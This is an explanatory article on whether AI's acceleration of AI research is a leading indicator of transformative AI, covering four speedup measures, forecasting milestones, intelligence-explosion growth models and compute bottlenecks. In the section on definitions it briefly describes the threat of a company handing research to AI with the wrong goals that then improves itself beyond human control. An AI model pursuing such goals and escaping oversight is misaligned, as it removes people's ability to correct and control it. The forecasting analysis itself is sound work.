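# AI research speedup as an indicator of transformative AI

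## The claim and the quantities it refers to

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models for much of the work of developing the next ones. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models also run experiments and have begun to propose them. To the extent that this help speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and can then help more. Some forecasters therefore watch the size of the speedup as a leading indicator of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the event it is used to predict, as orders for machine tools change before factory output.

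The claim has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that research speedup is the decisive indicator, so a forecaster should follow it even when computing power, benchmark scores, company revenue and gross domestic product (GDP) suggest a different forecast. The weak form is only that research speedup is one of the most informative indicators and should be watched alongside the others.

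Few people defend the strong form without qualification. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, comes close when it calls AI's acceleration of AI research "the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains". But rapid capability gains are a narrower outcome than a transformed world, and the report advises decision-makers to combine several imperfect signals rather than trust any one. An essay from early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, ranks the extent of the acceleration as probably the most important question, but turns to other signs because people outside the leading companies may never learn the answer.

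The weak form has more open supporters. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to Anthropic's statements about its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes measures of speedup as "some of the most relevant metrics to track". *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, makes a narrower case. It contrasts such measures with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. The note tentatively suggests that even rough estimates of speedup allow much tighter forecasts.

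In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts for many reasons, the biggest of which was an outside estimate of how much faster progress had become at one company, Anthropic.

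### Transformative AI and its definitions

A comparison with the industrial revolution doesn't settle which effects count as transformative, and forecasters use different criteria, some of them economic. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 per cent of economic activity. Sarma and colleagues use a looser definition, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters are more concerned about humans losing control, and for them that loss is the transformation that matters. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company will hand its research to AI with the wrong goals and let that AI improve itself. Anthropic also lists loss of human control among the risks of AI that builds its own successors.

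The choice of definition favours some indicators over others. Under an economic definition, GDP measures the outcome itself and revenue measures part of it. Research speedup is several steps upstream, because models have to improve and firms then have to adopt them despite inertia, regulation and entrenched interests. Under a control definition, research speedup tracks the dangerous process directly. The decisive events could happen inside one company's data centres before anything shows up in national accounts, which is the core of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's case against GDP.

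The choice of target can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar target, was 69 years later, in 2116. Someone who ranks research speedup first among indicators has usually already decided that capability or control matters more than adoption.

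### Rival indicators and four tests

Compute, short for computing power, is the processing capacity developers can use to build and run models. Its trends are fairly regular because they depend on hardware economics and capital investment.

Benchmarks are standard tests for models. The leading ones often saturate within two years of release, which means models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A capabilities index partly avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI.

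Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. GDP, the total output of an economy, would show AI's combined effect across all industries.

A good leading indicator changes early, distinguishes worlds where transformative AI is near from worlds where it is far off, has a causal link to the outcome, and is measurable.

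Research speedup is an early indicator of transformative AI. AI companies face few of the barriers that slow AI adoption elsewhere, so a useful model changes work there first.

Whether research speedup distinguishes short timelines from long ones depends on its size. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the slowest and fastest plausible scenarios and looks for observations that would differ between them. In its slow scenario, AI doubles the speed of the human researchers looking for the next breakthrough, yet the overall order of things has not changed drastically by 2035. A doubling is therefore compatible with long timelines, but larger speedups are harder to reconcile with them. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. If the true figure had been 4, its median estimate for the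 full automation of coding would have dropped from about four years away to about 1.3.

Advocates stress the causal link most, since faster research produces better AI, which speeds research further. It is less clear that this link drives their forecasts. Redwood Research attributes almost all of its hypothetical revision to a different inference, that a large speedup would show AI is already more advanced than it had seemed. Used that way, the speedup indicates present ability, whether or not it causes further progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two inferences. Evidence of a speedup can mean that AI will fully automate AI research soon, or that progress will keep accelerating once that happens. He updated strongly towards the former and only moderately towards the latter.

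The main weakness of this indicator is that it is hard to measure. A few companies hold the relevant facts and have commercial reasons to keep them private, and Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' inferences from indirect signs to be far less reliable than internal monitoring. Access to internal evidence solves only part of the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Benchmarks used to have a clear measurement advantage, but it is shrinking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic also points out that no benchmark score can show how much faster a model makes the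 people who use it.

### Four quantities

"AI makes research three times faster" can mean at least four things, and much confusion in this debate comes from people comparing numbers that measure different things.

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up the writing of software, for the same work. If a program that would have taken eight days by hand takes one day with AI, coding uplift is 8. The work has to be the same because people with AI also write software they would not have bothered to write without it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the example of a tool from his own workplace that draws a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such code may take a twentieth of the time it would have taken without AI and still add little to anyone's research.

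*Researcher uplift* is how many times faster a researcher would have to do all their work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. Redwood Research, which calls this serial labour acceleration, imagines a company choosing between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for every employee doing everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of 10 to a time-warp bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside.

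Making researchers ten times faster increases output much more than hiring ten times as many, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. The share of work that AI performs does not determine researcher uplift either. If AI writes 90 per cent of the code, it has not made anyone ten times faster, because people still have to decide what the code should do, explain that to the AI and check the result.

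*Research speedup* is the factor by which AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress, accounting for limits on computing power for experiments. Algorithmic progress means finding ways to get more capability out of the same hardware. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) call this factor the AI R&D progress multiplier. They ask how many weeks of progress without AI would equal one week with it, assuming compute doesn't grow much in either case. If the answer is five weeks, the research speedup is 5.

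*Pace of progress* is the rate at which a developer's models gain capability from all causes, relative to an earlier period. Forecasters often express capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, but they can also use a capabilities index. Pace of progress is the only one of the four quantities that can rise without help from AI, since a company that buys more chips will also progress faster. People who agree on the pace of progress can therefore still disagree about research speedup. According to Cotra, METR found that AECI had risen about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half if Anthropic expanded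 its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity.

### One laboratory, four numbers

Suppose that, before AI, a laboratory's researchers spent half their time writing code. AI now lets them write code eight times as fast and helps with nothing else, so coding uplift is 8. For comparison, Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

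The other half of the job, which includes reading, thinking and choosing what to try, takes as long as before. Extra code is less valuable when ideas are scarce. Kwa applies a standard economic model to this case, which here reduces to the geometric mean of 8 and 1, and gets a researcher uplift of 2.83.

These faster researchers share the same chips as before, so their experiments have to wait for chips to become free. Redwood Research prefers to weight labour slightly more than compute, which gives a research speedup of 1.77. The weights are judgement calls, and the range that Redwood Research finds at least somewhat plausible gives speedups from about 1.4 to 2.1.

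Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the remaining third to growth in training compute. The laboratory's AI does not speed up the growth in compute, and overall progress ends up about 1.5 times as fast as before.

| Quantity | What runs faster | Value in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Writing the same software | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | All of a researcher's work | 2.8 |
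| Research speedup | Algorithmic progress | 1.8 |
| Pace of progress | Capability gains from all causes | 1.5 |

A press officer could truthfully announce the 8 and a sceptic could truthfully reply with the 1.5.

People tend to underrate the small numbers at the bottom of the table, because working backwards from them gives a much larger researcher uplift. Cotra calculates that for AI to double the pace of progress, algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast, which requires a researcher uplift of roughly 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has multiplied the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7, and they likewise note that this is a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

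Specialists can confuse these quantities too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires, among other things, a doubling of progress. Kwa calculates that the company would reach it at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research calculates 5.3. Both use the same weights for labour and compute, but the results differ because Kwa doubles research speedup and Redwood Research doubles the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the policy's July 2026 wording refers to overall capabilities progress, so 5.3 looks like the right figure.

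The bottom row can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the laboratory triples its experiment compute, the computing power it uses to test ideas, while its AI stays the same. With the same weights, algorithmic progress speeds up by a further factor of about 1.6, and the pace of progress rises from 1.5 to about 2.3. An outsider who saw only the models coming out would have good reason to suspect a breakthrough in automation, even though none had occurred.

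### Two milestones

Forecasts in this field often give dates for milestones rather than values of an uplift. Two recur, both from the AI Futures Project.

The Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it more briefly as the full automation of coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The two differ mainly in what researchers call taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. An Automated Coder can lack taste, in which case humans would still set the direction. Lifland and colleagues add a later stage, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks,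 not just AI research.

Earlier versions of these milestones were more demanding. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, a company with a "superhuman coder" could use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher had to meet the same standard across all AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but estimated a research speedup of only 5 because the company would still have to wait for experiments to finish and work out what to try next. They estimated a speedup of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher.

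## The feedback-loop argument

Kokotajlo and Lifland's speedups of 5 and 25 describe how fast research would run with AI of a given ability. They don't show whether that speedup would lead to further speedups. The idea that it could is about sixty years old, but attempts to measure the strength of this feedback loop are much more recent. The estimates are compatible both with progress that keeps speeding up and with progress that peters out.

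### From Good to Forethought

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that Good assumed this step could repeat, with each machine designing a better successor. Good was also too confident in saying "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on an input the machines can't supply.

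In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in which ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, applied this kind of model to AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An earlier forecasting model, Bio Anchors, had assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, both rates depend on research effort, and AI can supply part of that effort long before it can supply all of it.

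He guessed that by the time AI could readily perform 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20 to 40 per cent of those in AI research, speeding up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, this kind of automation cut the time AI took to go from 20 per cent to 100 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5. He estimated a 50 per cent chance that this would take less than three years, and about a 25 per cent chance that it would take less than one.

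Davidson also expected AI research to be automated earlier than the economy as a whole. When he measured the time from 20 per cent to 100 per cent automation of AI research, the probability of an interval under three years fell from 50 to about 30 per cent. Someone watching AI research would probably see the process start earlier, and have longer to react, than someone watching the economy.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, asks more narrowly whether better software alone would keep progress accelerating once AI can do all AI research, if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson don't expect the stock to stay fixed, but they assume it does to isolate the part of the loop that could move fastest. A company can use better software at once, while new chips have to be manufactured first.

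### The premises

The argument for watching research speedup has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can do AI research. (Empirical.)
2. More research yields better AI. (Empirical.)
3. Better AI does more research. (Partly arithmetic, partly empirical.)
4. So the speedup shows before AI's wider effects. (A conclusion, which also needs the empirical assumption that AI companies put AI to work sooner than other industries do.)

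AI can already do some AI research, but how much is an open question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. It also cites research debugging tasks at OpenAI that GPT-6 can't complete but experienced researchers can, in hours or days.

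AI research has a long record of producing better AI. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Forethought, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. These records don't show how much extra research each further doubling will take.

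Better AI adds to research in two ways. The first is by letting the same chips run more copies of a model. If a model needs half as much computing power, twice as many copies can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the text OpenAI can generate in a day by the amount a model generates when doing a day's worth of research work. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

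The other way is through capability, when a new model does a task better than its predecessor or does one its predecessor couldn't. There is no agreed method for converting such improvements into a number of researchers. In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than they know anyone else's. Davidson adds that before putting much effort into selling its best model, a company might prefer to use it to build a better one.

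All three premises can be true while progress slows down. A loop exists as soon as AI contributes anything to AI research, but it sustains an acceleration only if each improvement adds research effort faster than the next improvement requires it.

### The growth model

Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the total never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings follow. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, because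 the workforce also doubles each time.

The general version needs two quantities. Let A be the level of software and C the cumulative amount of research done so far, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. Forethought assumes that

A = C^r

where r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to the level of software, so C grows at a rate of k × A for some constant k.

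To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But at every stage there is also twice as much effort as at the same stage of the previous doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra effort gives

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, this ratio is 1 and software improves exponentially at a constant rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

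If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, each later doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before. The next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. The times form a geometric series that sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that software improves without limit within that time.

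Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally, since something would interrupt the process first. One possible limit is generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. He shows that software can't reach infinity in finite time unless generation time shrinks towards zero. This limit could matter early. About 15 months into the example, a doubling takes only three months, and a training run for a leading model can already take that long or longer. Forethought expects long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because some improvements need no retraining and more efficient algorithms can shorten the runs. Ord also identifies growth paths, left out of the simple equation, that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. So a minimum generation time would prevent software from reaching infinity in finite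 time, but progress could still be very fast.

If r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, so after a first doubling of six months the next three take about 8, 11 and 15 months. Progress can still be dramatic if the starting pace is high. Forethought considers a case where full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to what the leading systems now gain in a year from software, hardware and spending combined.

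In reality r wouldn't stay constant, because software on a fixed stock of chips must eventually approach physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore uses three parameters: the initial speedup from automating research, r, and the distance to those limits. It gives a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would be.

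### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the first equation holds regardless of who does the work. If software and cumulative research both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. Forethought gives a crude example for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which makes r about 4. Forethought advises treating that figure with particular caution.

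Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces more careful statistical methods. For computer vision, it measures output by the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard, and input by the number of researchers in the field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI and counts the distinct authors publishing in each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability.

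| What the estimate covers | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software on fixed hardware | None | 0.5 to 2 | Forethought, by judgement |
| Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Capability of AI models | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | Tadepalli |

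Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Epoch AI's figures for other kinds of software vary just as widely, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problem.

Better statistics alone wouldn't close these gaps, because the data measure something slightly different from what the argument depends on. The loop depends on how cheaply a company can run AI researchers, but most of the estimates measure how cheaply it can train a model. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing fast. Some algorithms only help when run on large amounts of hardware, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower when the stock of chips is fixed. However, most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and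 capture gains in capability poorly, which could make them too low.

Forethought raised the historical estimates to between 1 and 4 to allow for the omitted improvements, then cut them to its final range of 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed. The cut for fixed hardware matters most and has the least data behind it. Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for limited computing power reduces the returns about threefold, to below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that an explosion needs far stricter conditions if labour can't easily replace computing power.

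The choice of equation also affects how fast an explosion would be. A fuller version of the model splits r into λ ÷ β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from putting more researchers to work at the same time and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They calculate that if the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

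But the standard model caps λ at 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r still about 1.39, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The threshold is r = 1 in both versions, and the extra six months come entirely from how the same r divides into its two parts.

Tadepalli's two figures reflect a deeper criticism of using a single r. The simple model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. He points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model has a range of research tasks, only some of which AI can do. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for those tasks, but the tasks that still need humans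 eventually limit overall progress. Greater capability lets AI take over tasks from people, but spreads a fixed amount of computing power across more of them. In his model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli estimated the returns to capability by combining the trend in METR's time horizon with the distribution of how long research and software tasks take people. Efficiency was the likelier obstacle, with the lower return in 80 per cent of his simulations. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. The simulations didn't include the possibility that experiments run short of computing power.

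### Forecasting without knowing r

A forecaster who learns that AI has doubled the speed of research still doesn't know r, because the same speedup could occur whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating progress or die out.

The value of r matters less over a short horizon. In the two worked cases, software doubles in the first six months whether r is 1.5 or 0.7. After a year it has improved about 4.9-fold with r at 1.5 and 3.4-fold with r at 0.7, and after two years about 190-fold and 8-fold. A speedup measures the current pace of research, which largely determines progress in the first year, but the value of r dominates from the second year on.

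These cases assume that AI does all the research, which isn't true yet. Suppose instead that each doubling of the software level multiplies research effort by 2^q, where q is less than 1 because people still do much of the work. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − q) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates without outside help only if r × q is greater than 1. At r = 1.5, q has to exceed two thirds, so each doubling of the software level would have to raise the research speedup by at least 59 per cent. Estimating q requires a series of speedup measurements taken as the models improve, rather than a single one.

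Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4-fold at that rate, compared with fourfold at the threshold. By this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

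Both numbers are uncertain. The 9 per cent relies on reported uplift among engineers, so any exaggeration in those reports carries over to it. The 15 per cent depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is also why r is uncertain.

The rate of efficiency progress, meaning how fast the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls, may be more useful to measure than research speedup for predicting whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about that outcome, against 24 per cent for all the other inputs to his model together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Research speedup is a natural measure for predicting when AI research will be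 automated, but efficiency progress looks at least as important for predicting what happens after that.

### Running to stand still

Sarma and colleagues object that rising automation may not be a sign of acceleration, because the field may need more automation just to keep up its current pace. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. For example, they can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they need to find other improvements.

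The growth model shows how strong this objection could be. To keep its software doubling every six months, a laboratory has to increase its research effort 2.5-fold every year if r is 1.5, and about sevenfold if r is 0.7. In the past it could do this by hiring people and buying chips. If it stops doing both, and AI doubles the speed of its research over the next year, progress still slows down. The research speedup really is 2, because progress would have slowed more without AI, but an outsider who took that number as evidence of acceleration would be wrong.

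Advocates of the loop can reply that their model already includes this effect. Ideas getting harder to find is why r is finite, and the historical estimates of r come from fields where this was happening. They argue that a company that has automated its research gets more research effort from every improvement in its software, whereas one that relies on people has to recruit them. At r = 1.5, a doubling of software raises the research needed for the next doubling by 59 per cent but, under full automation, raises the supply of research by 100 per cent.

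This reply works only if automation is nearly complete and r is above 1. While people still do much of the research, the objection can be correct even if an explosion comes later. The objection is also a good reason not to measure acceleration by the share of work that AI does.

If AI were only making up for research problems getting harder, capability would keep rising at its old rate as automation spread. Anthropic's internal capabilities index has recently risen faster than before, which is hard to explain this way, although growth in the company's computing power may account for some of the acceleration.

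## Computing power as a limit on research speedup

The simple growth model treats research effort as one quantity that rises with the number of AI researchers. Real AI research also uses a lot of computing power. Theory rarely settles whether a change to a model will help, so researchers have to train a model with the change and measure the result. A researcher might need an afternoon to code a new way of mixing the training data, and then several days on hundreds of chips to test it. Tadepalli points out that ideas and computing power are not much use without each other. Ideas go untested when chips are short, and there are few experiments worth running when good ideas are short.

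Cunningham and colleagues list four inputs that could run short as AI takes over research: human labour for the parts AI can't do, compute for experiments, inference compute to run the AIs doing the research, and compute to train the final model. Most of the argument concerns experiment compute. Better AI increases the supply of labour without adding chips, and the AIs doing the research may compete with experiments for the same chips.

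### The slowest step

Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, that work takes half a day and the project takes 5.5 days, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the experiments would still take five days, so the project could never run more than twice as fast.

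This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast and the rest runs at its old speed, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

which never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p). For a tenfold speedup, AI has to accelerate at least 90 per cent of the work, however good it is at that work.

The law assumes that every project keeps the same steps in the same amounts. A laboratory with plenty of labour but few chips would probably change how it works, for example by putting more thought into each experiment and running fewer. How much this helps depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

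### Two production functions

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for output given the amount of each input. Let L be research labour, K experiment compute and R the rate of algorithmic progress, in units that make all three equal to 1 before AI helps. The Cobb-Douglas function is

R = L^a × K^(1 − a)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If a is 0.5, four times as much labour doubles R, and another fourfold increase doubles it again. Each doubling takes more labour than the last, but there is no ceiling.

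The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is more general:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and with compute fixed at 1, R approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ).

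The table gives R for a fixed stock of chips and equal weights on labour and compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | No ceiling |

The top row is Amdahl's law and gives the same values, 1.8 and 2, as the ten-day project. Davidson uses the same formula and weights in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) to reconstruct an argument by Epoch AI. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ for labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today on a fixed stock of chips. The other economic estimates that Davidson cites imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

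With ten times the labour, R is 2.8 if its ceiling is 32 and 3.2 if it has no ceiling. No one can measure research speedup precisely enough to distinguish these values, so a speedup of today's size is weak evidence about whether a limit lies ahead. It can rule out only the strictest limits. For example, with equal weights and fixed compute, a research speedup of 2.5 would be impossible if σ were 0.5.

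### Converting between the quantities

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's response to Anthropic, thinks AI research is closer to a Cobb-Douglas function than to a CES function with a low ceiling, at least for increases below about thirtyfold. He gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. The weights sum to 1 because he assumes that a company with X times faster staff and X times the experiment compute would progress X times as fast.

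If experiment compute stays fixed, his formula gives

research speedup = researcher uplift^0.55

so a research speedup of 2 needs an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Doubling the pace of progress takes more, because a third of it comes from growth in training compute. The research speedup S has to satisfy ⅔ × S + ⅓ = 2. That makes S 2.5, and the uplift 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

Greenblatt also finds weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, and they change the answer a great deal.

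| Weight of labour | Uplift for a research speedup of 2 | Uplift for a doubled pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the extreme case, modelling algorithmic progress as a function of experiment compute alone. It defends this assumption as plausible and mathematically convenient. Under that assumption, making researchers more productive would have no effect on algorithmic progress.

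Cotra assumes labour and compute are equally important, so her uplift of 4 to 9 is the square of a research speedup of 2 to 3. She first estimated that speedup at 2.5 to 3, then widened the range because both the size of Anthropic's acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her range is higher than Greenblatt's figure of 3.5 mostly because she targets a doubling of the pace of progress, not just of the research speedup. That change alone raises Greenblatt's figure to 5.3, and equal weights raise it to 6.3, close to the middle of her range. Her final figure of about 10 is higher still because she uses the top of her range for research speedup and accounts for diminishing returns, which Greenblatt sets aside.

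Diminishing returns matter more the longer an acceleration lasts. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast as before, then in the time one doubling of efficiency used to take, they will go through one and a half extra doublings. If r, the returns to research effort, is 1.5, keeping up the new pace then takes twice the research effort it would have taken without those extra doublings. With Greenblatt's weights, the required uplift rises from 5.3 to about 19. Cotra's allowance for diminishing returns is modest by comparison, though she calls it very uncertain.

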